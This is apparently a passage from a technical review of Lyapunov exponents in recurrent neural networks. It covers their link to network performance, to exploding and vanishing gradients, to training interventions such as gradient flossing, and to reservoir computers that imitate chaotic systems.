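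In the second task, networks with 256 units predicted the next values of 20 signals from recordings of people walking, jumping and playing sports. The researchers trained 30 networks that differed in the range of their random starting weights. They expected the overall shape of the spectrum to matter more here, because the input has many dimensions. Networks with a higher mean exponent tended to have a lower loss.

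The paper shows these relationships as scatter plots, without coefficients. In the doctoral thesis *Interpretation and Optimization of Recurrent Neural Network Performance Through Lyapunov Exponents Methodology*, Vogt (2023) calls the correlations "moderate" and shows that they hold only over part of the range. In the character task, the loss hardly changed as the largest exponent rose above about −0.5 per step or the mean fell below about −4. Both changes happened late in training, after the loss had levelled off.

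The mean exponent fell as the character networks improved, but on the movement data a higher mean went with better performance. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the mean exponent alone whether a higher or lower value is better for a new network.

An exponent of −0.5 means that a disturbance shrinks to about 61% of its size at each character and to less than 1% after ten. That seems too fast for a network that uses context from much earlier in the text. The calculation leaves out the LSTM's cell values, so it probably misses the directions in which disturbances shrink most slowly, and the exponents can't be used to measure how long the network's memory lasts.

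The spectrum takes shape early in training. Six networks for the character task, each with different starting weights, had clearly different spectra before training but similar ones after a few epochs (passes through the training data). Training concentrated slow dynamics in a few directions, which left a small number of exponents near zero and made the rest more negative. The mean exponent settled quickly, but the largest exponent, which best tracked loss in the character task, settled considerably later.

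Because of this early change, Vogt and colleagues suggest using the spectrum to choose training settings before training has finished. As a first attempt, Vogt trained a neural network of 50 units to predict an LSTM's eventual loss from its spectrum, measured 40% of the way through training. The network correctly predicted that large LSTMs would do better than small ones when the starting weights were small, and worse when the starting weights were large, but its predictions for individual LSTMs were rough.

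### A learned summary of the whole spectrum

*Lyapunov-Guided Representation of Recurrent Neural Network Performance* replaces the hand-picked features with learned ones. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input to a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the input from that list. The input is a Lyapunov spectrum, and the autoencoder is also trained to predict, from the list, the loss of the network that the spectrum came from. A simple threshold on the main direction of variation in these lists separates good networks from poor ones.

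The study used three tasks:

- Reproducing a signal made of four sine waves, with 1,200 random networks trained by FORCE.
- Predicting characters, with 1,200 LSTMs of 64 to 512 units.
- Recognising handwritten digits, with 1,600 networks of eight architectures that received each image row by row.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of networks labelled good that really are good) and recall (the share of good networks that the classifier finds).

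| Classifier | Four sine waves | Characters | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest exponent | 0.504 | 0.859 | 0.566 |
| Mean exponent | 0.705 | 0.834 | 0.609 |
| First principal component of the spectrum | 0.703 | 0.860 | 0.608 |
| Autoencoder | 0.724 | 0.877 | 0.859 |

In the character and digit tasks, half the networks count as good. The classifiers label about half the networks good, so F1 is roughly the proportion of correct labels, and guessing would give 0.5. The autoencoder therefore labeled about 86% of the digit networks correctly, while the simple features were little better than guessing. On the other two tasks, its F1 was only about 0.02 higher than that of the best simple feature.

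The largest exponent was useless for the sine waves, perhaps partly because a network that oscillates steadily without input has a largest exponent of zero whether its waveform is right or wrong.

Before the digit networks had received any training, an autoencoder trained on spectra from several stages of training identified 93.8% of those that eventually succeeded (recall), and 77.0% of the networks it labelled good were good (precision). After one epoch of ten, recall was 91.5% and precision was 86.6%. A classifier based on the loss at that epoch had a precision of 95.1% but a recall of only 16.9%.

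The comparison probably understates how well early loss predicts final performance. The low recall suggests that the researchers required a network to have reached the final threshold after a single epoch, which few networks could do. A fairer test would rank the networks by early loss and label the better half as good. The description of the data is also inconsistent. It gives a total of 6,000 spectra but treats 1,800 as a fifth of them, so it is hard to tell how separate the test networks were from the training networks.

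A prediction made before training can depend only on the architecture and the starting weights, which strongly affect the spectrum. For example, none of the plain recurrent networks did well on the digits, so an autoencoder that recognised them from their spectra could label them poor without using any other information about their dynamics. Comparing it with a classifier given only the architecture and the starting range of the weights would show how much the spectrum adds.

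Among the digit networks, the spectrum did not always indicate the loss. Coupled oscillatory networks and antisymmetric networks both preserve information for a long time, and the examples shown have very similar spectra, with almost all exponents near zero, but the coupled oscillatory network's loss was about ten times higher. LSTMs and plain recurrent networks had clearly different spectra but similarly high losses. The autoencoder could group these networks by loss because its training included the losses.

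The method therefore predicts which of many candidates is likely to perform well, and this could save computing time. It does not explain how a particular network solves its task. The study lists the difficulty of interpreting the learned features as a drawback and suggests examining what each feature represents. Until someone does so, a good score indicates only where a network falls within a population of networks.

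### Does the spectrum reflect the task?

The two hypotheses of Vogt and colleagues come closest to connecting a whole spectrum with a task, because they are based on what each task requires. However, the experiments varied learning rate and dropout for the character task, but starting weights for the movement data, so the difference between the best predictors could come from the settings instead of the tasks. The later study supports this, since the largest and the mean exponent predicted performance almost equally well among character networks that differed in size and starting weights.

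Networks trained on the same task can have different spectra. Engelken and colleagues compared three training methods and found different exponents for the same oscillation. A network can also perform different tasks with the same exponents. After innate training, its stable two-second pattern can produce a timed pulse or handwriting, depending on the readout.

*Gradient-based learning drives robust representations in recurrent neural networks by balancing compression and expansion* (Farrell et al., 2022) reports a clearer connection between dimension and task. In recurrent networks trained to classify inputs, gradient descent compressed the activity to a dimension that matched the demands of the task. Some tasks first required the dimension to expand in the early time steps so that a linear readout could separate the classes, and networks that were strongly chaotic before training were particularly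 good at learning to expand and then compress. But Farrell and colleagues measured dimension from the variance of the activity, so the result does not carry over to the attractor dimension.

The positive finite-time exponents of the looped model that solved equations modulo 3 are more directly linked to a problem's content, but they describe the model's dynamics on the way to an answer, not a long-run spectrum.

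An experiment on how a task affects the long-run spectrum would keep the architecture, starting weights and training method fixed and change one requirement of the task. For instance, networks could learn to generate one, two or three rhythms whose periods have no common multiple. If training succeeded without leaving chaos, the spectra should have at least one, two and three zero exponents respectively, one for each rhythm. The spectrum would give the number of rhythms but not their frequencies or waveforms.

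## Lyapunov exponents and the gradients used in training

A Lyapunov spectrum only loosely predicts how well a network will perform, but it is exactly related to the gradients used to train the network. Gradient descent depends on how a small change to a weight at one step affects the error at a later step. The change slightly disturbs the network's state, and this disturbance then grows or shrinks like any other.

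### The same product of Jacobians

Backpropagation through time applies the chain rule to the whole sequence of states. Let E(t) be the error at step t and θ one of the weights. The weight acts on the state at every step r up to t, and the gradient adds up these contributions:

∂E(t)/∂θ = Σᵣ [∂E(t)/∂x(t)] [M(t − 1) ⋯ M(r)] [∂x(r)/∂θ].

The right factor is the immediate effect of the weight on the state at step r, and the left factor is the effect of the state at step t on the error. The product of Jacobians between them is the one that defines the Lyapunov exponents.

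If the largest exponent is 0.1 per step, the Jacobian product multiplies a gradient contribution from 100 steps earlier by about e¹⁰, or 22,000. If it is −0.1, the factor is about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.000045. Researchers call these two problems exploding and vanishing gradients.

The whole sum can be far from zero even when the contributions from distant steps vanish. With an exponent of −0.1 and the other two factors constant, the contribution from 100 steps earlier makes up about four millionths of the total. The weights still change, but almost entirely in response to recent steps. With an exponent of 0.1, the ten longest products make up 63% of a sum over 100 steps, so distant steps outweigh recent ones.

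The eigenvalues of the individual Jacobians can be a misleading guide to how gradients grow or shrink. In the earlier example with two alternating matrices, an estimate based on the eigenvalues has the gradient shrinking by a factor of about a million over 20 steps, but it actually grows by a factor of about three million.

Backpropagation holds the input sequence fixed, so the relevant exponents for a network with input are the conditional ones, or their finite-time values if the sequence is short. In *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025) computed exponents for a different system, in which the weights evolve by gradient descent.

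### Bounded and diverging gradients

In *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2022) proved theorems about how gradients behave for each kind of attractor. The theorems cover plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, gated recurrent units and piecewise-linear networks, with or without input.

The first theorem covers networks that converge to a stable fixed point or to a stable cycle that repeats exactly after a whole number of steps. Stable means that every eigenvalue of the product of the Jacobians around the cycle has absolute value less than 1. The derivative of the final state with respect to the starting state then shrinks exponentially, and the loss gradient stays bounded however long the sequence is. The theorem guarantees this bound in all four types of network for trajectories on the attractor, but only in piecewise-linear networks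 for trajectories that start elsewhere in the basin.

The second theorem states that if the attractor is chaotic, then for almost every starting state in its basin, the product of Jacobians grows exponentially and the loss gradient diverges as the sequence gets longer. The exponential growth follows from the definition of a positive largest exponent, and Oseledets's theorem extends it from the attractor to almost all of the basin.

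A third theorem covers motion on a torus, where the largest exponent is zero. The product of Jacobians may grow or shrink, but more slowly than any exponential.

In the first theorem, a "cycle" is a sequence of states that repeats exactly. A continuous-time network on a closed orbit has a zero exponent, but when a computer simulates it in discrete steps, its states usually never repeat exactly, so it belongs with the torus. The gradient can still grow, because changing a weight may change the oscillation's frequency. If a small weight change raises the frequency by 0.1%, the phase shifts by 0.36 degrees after one period and by 36 degrees after 100, so the gradient of the phase grows in proportion to time.

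All three theorems describe the limit of very long sequences, and gradients can behave differently over shorter ones. Mikhaeil and colleagues estimated a largest exponent of 0.016 per time step for temperature readings from a weather station in Jena. In a network with that exponent, gradients would grow about fivefold over 100 steps, which is harmless, but about nine millionfold over 1,000. The looped models that solve puzzles eventually settle at fixed points, but their finite-time exponents are positive, so gradients can grow before the models settle.

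For chaotic data, the theorems create a dilemma. A network that cannot be chaotic cannot reproduce the data, and one that can be chaotic has exploding gradients. Mikhaeil and colleagues respond by changing the training procedure instead of the network. At regular intervals, they replace the network's state with one computed from the observed data, which they obtain by inverting the linear readout. This puts the network back on the true trajectory and cuts the chain of Jacobians at that step. The interval comes from the largest exponent of the data:

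τ = ln 2 / λ₁.

Over this interval a tiny disturbance doubles on average, so the chain never multiplies a gradient by much more than 2. The interval is about 43 steps for the Jena temperatures.

The best intervals in the experiments agreed well with this formula for the Lorenz system, a forced oscillator and the Jena data. Gradient clipping, a standard remedy that limits the gradient's length, gave much worse results. Clipping shortens an exploding gradient, but the gradient's direction still comes mostly from the longest products. Cutting the sequence into pieces of the same length without correcting the state also failed, so the corrections matter as well as the interval.

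One weakness is that the exponent is a property of the data, so an untrained network may have a very different one. The factor of 2 applies only once the network has learned to behave like its target.

### Pushing exponents towards zero

If exponents near zero let gradients survive, we could try to adjust the exponents directly. Engelken (2023), in *Gradient Flossing*, did this with an extra loss,

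L = λ₁² + λ₂² + ⋯ + λₖ²,

which is smallest when the k largest exponents are all zero. Gradient descent on this loss changes the recurrent and input weights. Engelken minimised it in separate episodes, either before training on a task (preflossing) or between periods of training.

The calculation runs the QR algorithm along an input sequence and then differentiates the result. For a single exponent, the algorithm carries a unit vector q(n) and computes

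λ₁ = (1/T) Σₙ ln |M(n) q(n)|.

A weight affects each term directly through the Jacobian M(n), and indirectly through the vector q(n) and the state x(n), which sets the slopes in M(n). With several exponents, the QR decomposition replaces the rescaling of q(n), and backpropagation uses a known formula for the derivative of each decomposition.

Rescaling keeps this gradient from exploding or vanishing along the path through q(n), because the influence of an old vector on the current one fades at the rate λ₂ − λ₁. The path through the state still contains the ordinary product of Jacobians, so the gradient along it can explode if the network is strongly chaotic. Most of Engelken's networks were not chaotic at the start, although some networks of rectified linear units were, and flossing quickly stabilised them. Flossing did not reach positive target values, possibly because the gradient exploded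 along the state path.

Engelken tested the method on tasks with an adjustable delay of d steps, using networks of 80 units. In the copy task, the output must equal the input from d steps earlier. Ordinary networks did not learn this reliably beyond a delay of 20, whereas preflossed networks learned it at a delay of 40. A harder task required the exclusive-or (XOR) of two binary inputs, one from d/2 steps earlier and the other from d steps earlier. Ordinary networks performed at chance at delays of 40 or more. Preflossed networks did better but were at chance by a delay of 70. At that delay, networks that were also flossed during training exceeded 80% accuracy.

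Longer delays required more exponents near zero. This makes sense because the input never stops, so at a delay of d the network must hold the last d inputs at once, and a delay of 70 nearly fills a network of 80 units. Engelken points out that the delay and the amount of stored information always increase together in these tasks, so the experiments cannot separate their effects.

The cost was modest. In one experiment, 500 epochs of preflossing took about 37 seconds and 10,000 epochs of training took about 1,680.

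#### What else flossing changes

Flossing intervenes on the exponents, so it is stronger evidence that they affect training than a correlation between spectra and loss is. But it also changes the weights and everything that depends on them, so an improvement could have another cause.

Some of the evidence supports the intended mechanism. At a delay of 70, the gradient with respect to the starting state stayed below 10⁻⁶ in a network without flossing. Each episode of flossing raised it above 10⁻². Accuracy rose above chance only after this gradient had become large, sometimes hundreds of epochs later. Penalising the size of the weight matrix's eigenvalues, or the individual Jacobians, did not give the same improvement. The order and combination of the Jacobians therefore seem to matter, as in the two-matrix example.

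Flossing also made the weight updates act along more directions. The 20th and 40th singular values of the weight gradient jumped during each flossing episode, while the first barely changed. This is probably because flossing narrows the gap between Lyapunov exponents, which makes the condition number grow more slowly. Flossing could therefore help as much by increasing the number of usable directions as by changing the size of the gradient.

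When Engelken repeated flossing every 100 epochs throughout training, accuracy fell almost to chance after each episode, then recovered quickly but never reached 100%. Engelken suggests a trade-off between keeping many exponents near zero and solving XOR. Slopes below 1 shrink disturbances, so keeping many exponents near zero favours units on the steep, almost linear part of the tanh curve, while XOR needs the curve's nonlinearity. This explanation is consistent with the results in purely linear networks, where flossing helped with copying but not with XOR.

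After training on a related XOR task with delay d, successful networks had a largest exponent of roughly −0.2 exp(−0.03d). For delays of 20, 40 and 70, this gives −0.11, −0.06 and −0.024 per step, so the slowest-decaying disturbance keeps 11%, 9% and 18% of its size over the delay. The exponent indicates how long the networks can retain information but not whether they compute XOR, since a network that only copies its input over the same delay also needs directions in which disturbances decay slowly.

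### Evaluating a network in parallel

The same product of Jacobians affects how fast a computer can run a network. Normally the computer has to finish each state before it can start the next. In *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025) studied methods that guess the whole trajectory at once, then reduce the mismatch between each guessed state and the state that the update rule gives from the guessed state before it. Each iteration linearises the network around the current guess and solves the resulting linear problem with a parallel scan.

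This saves time only if a few iterations are enough. When the largest exponent is positive, many wrong trajectories have only a small mismatch. For example, if the guess has a tiny error in its first state and follows the update rule perfectly from there, the total mismatch is tiny, although the later states are completely wrong. An optimiser that tries to reduce the mismatch therefore gets almost no information about how to correct them.

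Gonzalez and colleagues express this with a number μ, the largest one for which

½ |∇F|² ≥ μF

holds for every guess, where F is half the sum of the squared mismatches. A small μ means that F can be almost flat far from the solution. They prove that

(1/a) (e^λ − 1)/(e^(λT) − 1) ≤ √μ ≤ min[(1/b) e^(−λ(T−1)), 1],

where λ is the largest exponent, T is the number of steps, and a and b allow for temporary departures from the long-run growth rate. With a = b = 1 and λ = −0.1, √μ is at least 0.095 for any length of sequence. With λ = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, it is at most about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. At λ = 0 the lower limit is 1/T, so a network with exponents very close to zero, which flossing aims for, is a borderline case.

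The proof assumes that the product of Jacobians grows at the same rate λ along every possible guess, up to the constants a and b. Many networks violate this assumption. For the one-unit network with g = 2, the growth rate is 0.69 along a guess that stays at 0 and −1.79 along one that stays at 0.96. Gonzalez and colleagues say that other assumptions could replace this one. They also tested a noisy system with two stable regions and an unstable region between them. Its largest exponent was −0.0145, and the number of iterations grew more slowly than the length of the sequence.

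Their main experiment used random tanh networks like those of Engelken and colleagues, with 20 random seeds and 50 exponents per seed. For sequences of 1,000 steps, the number of iterations rose sharply where the largest exponent crossed zero. On a graphics processor, the parallel method was about ten times faster than ordinary evaluation for stable networks and about ten times slower for chaotic ones.

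They also tested nine chaotic systems over 30,000 steps. For each, they built an observer, a copy that receives partial measurements of the original and converges to its state. The table gives five of the nine.

| System | Exponent | Iterations | Observer's exponent | Observer's iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 1.02 | 30,000 | −6.28 | 3 |
| ABC | 0.16 | 4,243 | −0.08 | 3 |
| Chua's circuit | 0.02 | 697 | −1.37 | 14 |
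| Thomas | 0.01 | 12,747 | −3.07 | 7 |
| Rössler | 0.01 | 29,288 | −0.07 | 7 |

The sign of the exponent separates the slow cases from the fast ones, but its size does not predict the number of iterations. The Rössler system needed about seven times as many iterations as the ABC system, although its exponent is much smaller. The 30,000 steps cover 300 time units, and an exponent of 0.01 produces only about twentyfold growth in that time.

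The number of iterations also depends on how strongly the Jacobian changes with the state. The method solves a linear network, whose Jacobian is constant, in one iteration, whatever its exponents. A negative largest exponent is therefore a good sign that a nonlinear network can run in parallel, but a positive one does not by itself show that it can't.

*Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026), a guide to these methods, uses the same criterion and calls a model "predictable" if its largest exponent is negative. The practical advice is to design networks that remain stable throughout training. Gonzalez and colleagues cite a recurrent language model with 7 billion parameters whose designers limit the size of its weight matrices to keep it stable. The method also needs a lot of memory, and versions that use less take more iterations.

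### Why activity collapses onto few dimensions

Recurrent networks often end up with low-dimensional activity after gradient descent. Since Jacobian products shape the gradient, they might seem to be the cause. Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *KPFlow*, tested this by splitting the effect of one training step into three operations:

change in activity = −P K P*(error).

P* carries the error backwards in time through the Jacobians, as backpropagation does. K converts the result into a weight change, and then into the resulting change in the state's velocity at each moment. P carries these velocity changes forwards through the Jacobians to give the new trajectory. The Lyapunov exponents are properties of P and P*, whose stretching factors grow as exp(λt).

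K can act along only a few directions if the network's activity has few dimensions. Gradient descent changes the recurrent weights by a sum of terms, each the product of a backward error signal and the firing rates at one moment. If the firing rates stay within a three-dimensional flat subspace, the weight change has rank at most three and can push the units' currents in at most three directions. Training the input weights adds at most one direction per input dimension.

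Hazelden and colleagues trained 500 tanh networks, with initial coupling strengths g from 0 to 3, to remember a point on a circle and reproduce it after a delay. They counted the components needed to explain 95% of the variance of each of the operations K and P. K needed only about seven components even at g = 3, while P needed many at every g, both before and after training. They conclude that K, not the Jacobian products, restricts learning to few dimensions.

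The evidence for this bottleneck is good, but the bottleneck does not fully explain the collapse. At g = 2.33, the activity needed about 40 principal components before training, and a series of low-rank changes does not have to remove the other directions. The limit on K also depends on the dimension of the activity, so low-dimensional activity is partly a cause of the bottleneck as well as a result. Training without K would be a direct test, but Hazelden and colleagues know of no practical way to do it. Dimension here means the dimension of the recorded activity, not the attractor dimension.

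Their networks also trained faster when g was large, although such networks start out chaotic and should have exploding gradients. The trials were finite, and training quickly removed the chaos. A positive exponent therefore does not always make a network hard to train, particularly on short sequences.

The exponents help explain whether error signals reach distant steps and how sensitive the state is to disturbances, but explaining what the network computes is a different problem. In the gradient formula, the target output appears only in the error factor, so if we trained the same network to compute XOR instead of copying its input, every Jacobian would be the same until the first weight update.

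In a second KPFlow experiment, Hazelden and colleagues trained 20 networks of gated recurrent units on four tasks, which required a response towards or away from a stimulus, with or without a memory period. Activity gradually aligned between tasks with the same response direction, while the memory requirement mattered less. This grouping was visible from the start of training in a measure of how the weight changes for one task affect the others. The exponents alone could not have predicted which tasks would align, because P acts on each trial separately and only K lets one trial influence another.

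## Networks trained to imitate chaotic systems

The correct Lyapunov spectrum for a network that imitates a chaotic system is the spectrum of that system, so researchers can compute both and see whether they match. For a network that remembers bits or classifies images, which has no correct spectrum, they can only look for correlations between its exponents and its performance.

### Closing the loop

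Most studies of this kind use reservoir computing, in which training changes only the readout. During training, the network receives the target's state u(n) at every step:

r(n+1) = tanh(A r(n) + B u(n) + b).

Here r(n) is the network's state, A holds the random recurrent weights, B holds the random input weights, and b is a set of constants. Least squares gives the readout weights W that bring W r(n) as close as possible to u(n). Because r(n) depends only on earlier inputs, W r(n) is a forecast one step ahead. The fit needs no backpropagation, so it avoids the exploding gradients that chaotic targets cause.

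To run the network on its own, the experimenter feeds the forecast back as the next input:

r(n+1) = tanh((A + BW) r(n) + b).

The Jacobian of this closed-loop network is D(n+1)(A + BW), where D(n+1) is the diagonal matrix of tanh slopes at the new step. The QR algorithm uses these Jacobians to compute the network's N Lyapunov exponents. Dividing the exponents by the time between samples converts them to the target system's units.

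### Two networks and the Lorenz system

In 2004, Jaeger and Haas used closed-loop reservoirs to make short-term forecasts of the Lorenz system. Pathak, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Using Machine Learning to Replicate Chaotic Attractors and Calculate Lyapunov Exponents*, examined whether such networks also reproduce the system's long-run behaviour. They trained two networks of 300 units on 5,000 samples, taken every 0.02 time units. The networks' settings differed only in the spectral radius, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of A. Both networks forecast the system well for a while and then drifted away from the true trajectory, as any forecast of a chaotic system must. The last column below is calculated with the Kaplan-Yorke formula.

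| System | Three largest exponents | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 0.91, 0.00, −14.6 | 2.06 |
| Network with spectral radius 1.2 | 0.90, 0.00, −10.5 | 2.09 |
| Network with spectral radius 1.45 | 0.01, −0.1, −9.9 | 1.1 |

The network with radius 1.2 kept moving like the Lorenz system, and a plot of each peak of the variable z against the next matched the same plot for the real system. The other network settled into what looked like a periodic orbit.

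Even the successful network had the wrong negative Lyapunov exponent. Pathak and colleagues attributed this to the layers of the Lorenz attractor, which are so thin that a network can reproduce the attractor's visible shape without reproducing them. Hart later gave a better explanation involving the exponents that the network has and the target lacks.

### Where the surplus exponents come from

A network of N units that imitates a system with d variables has N − d surplus exponents. *Geometric structure of ideal data-driven dynamical model using RfR method* (2026) calls these "spurious" and the system's own exponents "actual". The states of a faithful copy stay on a d-dimensional surface in its N-dimensional state space. Disturbances along the surface should behave as they do in the system, and the surplus exponents should describe how quickly the network returns to the surface after a disturbance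 pushes it off.

The training data do not determine those return rates, as a small example shows. Let the target alternate between 1 and −1 by the rule u(n+1) = −u(n), which has an exponent of 0. Two linear units receive it:

r₁(n+1) = 0.5 r₁(n) + u(n),

r₂(n+1) = u(n).

After a transient, r₁ = −(2/3)u and r₂ = −u. The readout w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ therefore reproduces the target perfectly for any of the infinitely many pairs of weights that satisfy (2/3)w₁ + w₂ = −1. The closed-loop network has two eigenvalues: −1, which gives the target's exponent, and 1.5 + w₁ + w₂, which gives the surplus exponent.

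| w₁ | w₂ | Surplus eigenvalue | Surplus exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| −0.46 | −0.69 | 0.35 | −1.06 |
| −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| 3 | −3 | 1.5 | +0.41 |

All four readouts have zero training error, but with the one in the last row, any departure from the trained pattern grows by half at every step, so the network cannot stay on it. The readout in the second row has the smallest weights that fit the data. Researchers usually penalise large readout weights or train on slightly noisy data, and both steer the fit away from solutions like the last row.

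An unstable surface is also easy to detect, because a network running by itself soon leaves it. This may be why Pathak and colleagues found no spurious positive exponents, which were a problem for older methods of estimating exponents from a time series.

In the first and third rows, the surplus exponent equals one of the two conditional exponents that the units had while the target drove them (−0.69 and −∞). Hart often found that the surplus exponents of larger networks also stayed close to the conditional exponents from training. A slow surplus exponent displaces the target's most negative exponent, as in a driven network. The Lorenz system's third exponent is −14.6, and the third exponent of networks trained on it mostly followed the larger of that value and the slowest conditional exponent. Networks that contracted fast enough reproduced −14.6 accurately, so the thin layers cannot be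 the obstacle.

The spectral radius largely controls this contraction. If every slope of tanh were 1, each step would multiply the size of a disturbance by the spectral radius. The third column below gives the corresponding factor for the target's fastest contraction, and the network has to contract faster than that.

| Target | Most negative exponent | Fraction left after one sample | Spectral radius above which the match failed |
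|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz, standard parameters | −14.6 | 0.75 | about 0.8 |
| Lorenz, modified parameters | −26.5 | 0.59 | about 0.7 |
| Qi, a four-variable system | −35.12 | 0.70 | about 0.9 |

The observed limits are somewhat higher than the fractions, presumably because real slopes are below 1 and add contraction. Hart trained 1,000 networks at each spectral radius and kept the ten whose output had the most accurate power spectrum, so these limits describe the best networks rather than typical ones.

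A network can get a Lyapunov exponent wrong and still have the right attractor dimension. The Qi system's exponents are 3.26, 0, −4.14 and −35.12. The first three sum to less than zero, so the Kaplan–Yorke formula for the dimension does not use the fourth. Slow networks got the fourth exponent wrong but still had the right dimension, about 2.79. For the Lorenz system, the wrong exponent is in the formula's denominator, and the dimension rose sharply as the network's contraction slowed.

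Fast contraction did not worsen the results in these tests. Hart obtained good results even with a spectral radius of zero, which leaves the network without memory. But these networks didn't need memory, because they received every variable of the target. A network that receives only one variable has to infer the others from past inputs, and Hart expects a trade-off in that case between having enough memory and contracting fast enough.

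### Separating the target's exponents from the surplus

A researcher who does not know the target's exponents needs another way to tell them from the network's surplus exponents. Kobayashi, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *On the attractor in a high-dimensional neural network dynamics of reservoir computing*, found one by examining the directions in which small perturbations grow or shrink, as well as the rates. They trained networks of 40 units, with spectral radii from 0.001 to 0.2, on two million steps of the Hénon map, a chaotic rule for two variables with exponents of 0.419 and −1.623 per step.

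The largest exponent was within 1% of the true value at every radius. The system's negative exponent also appeared at every radius. It ranked second at radii up to 0.01 but third at 0.1, where a surplus exponent ranked above it. Most of the surplus exponents rose by about 2.3, or ln 10, whenever the radius increased tenfold. This is expected if the recurrent weights alone govern these directions, since multiplying A by ten multiplies each step's effect on a disturbance by ten. Retraining at several radii and noting which exponents barely change is therefore a first test for surplus exponents that takes little compute.

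The geometric test uses covariant Lyapunov vectors, one for each exponent. The dynamics carry the direction of each vector at one moment to its direction at the next. Only the first of the QR algorithm's perpendicular vectors has this property. Kobayashi and colleagues estimated the plane tangent to the surface at each state from nearby states on the same trajectory, then measured the angle between this plane and each covariant vector. At a radius of 0.001, the vectors of the first two exponents lay in the plane and the third pointed out of it. At radii where the third exponent matched the target's, its vector lay in the plane.

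They also computed exponents within the surface alone. They picked two states within 0.001 of the current one, in roughly perpendicular directions, and followed both until the directions agreed to within a few degrees. This gave the direction of growth, and a third nearby state gave the perpendicular direction in the plane. The second exponent came out close to −1.623, even at radii where the ordinary calculation gave a surplus exponent larger than this one.

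These results support the idea of a copy on a surface, but the surface may not be smooth at the larger radii. The attractor's box-counting dimension matched the true value of 1.258 at small radii but rose at the largest, where enlarged plots showed a thicker attractor. The restricted exponents depend on neighbours up to 0.001 apart, so they could describe a surface that looks smooth at that distance but is crumpled at smaller scales. The method also requires the surface's dimension in advance. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest estimating it by box counting, which is impractical for attractors of more than a few dimensions.

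*Dynamical system analysis of a data-driven model constructed by reservoir computing* (2021) compared three Lyapunov exponents of a model of the Lorenz system with the system's own three. The exponents and the Kaplan-Yorke dimension agreed. The study also compared how the angle between growing and shrinking directions varies along the trajectory, which the exponents do not measure.

### A dimension inherited from the data

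Pathak and colleagues also trained a network of 9,000 units on the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, which describes chaotic waves on a ring. The target's Kaplan-Yorke dimension was about 15, and the network's first 26 Lyapunov exponents agreed well with the target's when they made the ring slightly uneven. The trained network's dimension is therefore less than 0.2% of its number of units. In random networks the dimension grows in proportion to the number of units, but a successful imitator has the same dimension as its target, so adding units should not raise it.

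The negative exponents were harder to learn than the positive ones. With measurement noise of up to 20% of the signal, the networks still reproduced the positive exponents, but their negative exponents became too negative. Learning reasonable negative exponents also took more than 20,000 training steps, or about 400 Lyapunov times (a Lyapunov time is 1/λ₁).

On a uniform ring, the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation has three zero Lyapunov exponents, which come from shifting the pattern in time, shifting it along the ring, and viewing it from a moving frame. The network reproduced only one of them. When Pathak and colleagues removed the other two from the equation's list, the remaining exponents matched. Missing two zero exponents lowers the Kaplan-Yorke dimension by exactly two.

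Only one of the missing zero Lyapunov exponents could be explained. The equation conserves the average height of the waves, so a single trajectory never shows what happens when that average changes, and the network cannot learn it. The Kaplan–Yorke formula counts this direction toward the equation's attractor dimension, although no trajectory moves along it. In that respect, the network's lower dimension describes the data better.

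In *Replicating chaotic dynamics from sparse sensors with recurrent latent states*, Williams, Kutz and Manohar (2026) measured the waves at only 25 of 128 points. A gated recurrent network compressed the last 60 measurements into 8 numbers for a short ring, or 18 for a ring twice as long. A reservoir then learned to predict these numbers one step ahead. Delay-embedding theory suggests that this can work because a long enough record of a few measurements generally determines the state of the whole system.

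The reservoir's 9 leading exponents for the short ring and 12 for the long one closely matched the true values. The Kaplan-Yorke dimension was 5.252 for the short ring (true value 5.235) and 10.250 for the long one (true value 9.919). However, Williams and colleagues, citing Pathak and colleagues, added one zero exponent to each learned spectrum before comparing. The reported dimensions appear to include it, in which case the networks' own dimensions are 4.252 and 9.250. The correction is reasonable for an equation with known symmetries, but making it for an unfamiliar system would require assuming part of the answer.

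### Accurate forecasts, wrong long-run behaviour

The Lorenz network with a spectral radius of 1.45 is a typical failure. Pathak and colleagues produced another when they trained a network with 5,000 units and a spectral radius of 3.1 on the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation. The forecast was again accurate at first, but the long-run output had the wrong power spectrum. Hart reports that networks with a tiny one-step error can still end up at a fixed point or on a limit cycle absent from the training data.

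The fit minimises errors in the next state, but the exponents depend on the Jacobian, which can be inaccurate even when the predicted states are accurate. Suppose a network approximates the doubling rule x → 2x mod 1 with a sinusoidal error of amplitude 0.001 and wavelength 0.005. The true slope is 2 everywhere, but the slope of the error reaches 0.001 × 2π/0.005 ≈ 1.26, so the learned slope varies between 0.74 and 3.26.

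*When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?* (2024) shows that a model can generalise in the ordinary sense, with small errors on unseen states, and still have the wrong long-run statistics or Lyapunov exponents. The theory instead requires C¹ generalisation, in which both the learned rule and its derivatives are close to the true ones. The proof also needs shadowing, which means that each long trajectory of the model stays close to some true trajectory, and it assumes that this true trajectory is typical. An exceptional trajectory, such as an unstable periodic orbit, would have different averages.

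This assumption is hard to check for a trained network. Pathak and colleagues recommend an easier test, which is to compare long runs of the network with the training data using quantities such as power spectra, correlations over time and moments, and they found that failures were usually obvious.

### What a matching spectrum certifies

If a smooth, reversible change of coordinates turns the target's motion into the network's motion on its surface, the network's exponents along that surface must equal the target's. A clear mismatch therefore rules out such a change of coordinates, apart from the complications with surplus and symmetry exponents, but a match doesn't prove that one exists. Williams and colleagues interpret their match as evidence that the compressed numbers are a smooth recoding of the true state, and acknowledge that it is not a proof.

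The doubling rule and the tent map have the same Lyapunov exponent but are not equivalent. The tent map sends x to 2x below one half and to 2 − 2x above it. Both rules stretch by a factor of 2 everywhere, so both have exponent ln 2, entropy rate ln 2 and dimension 1. The doubling rule has one fixed point, at 0, and the tent map has two, at 0 and 2/3. A reversible change of coordinates preserves the number of fixed points, so none can turn one system into the other.

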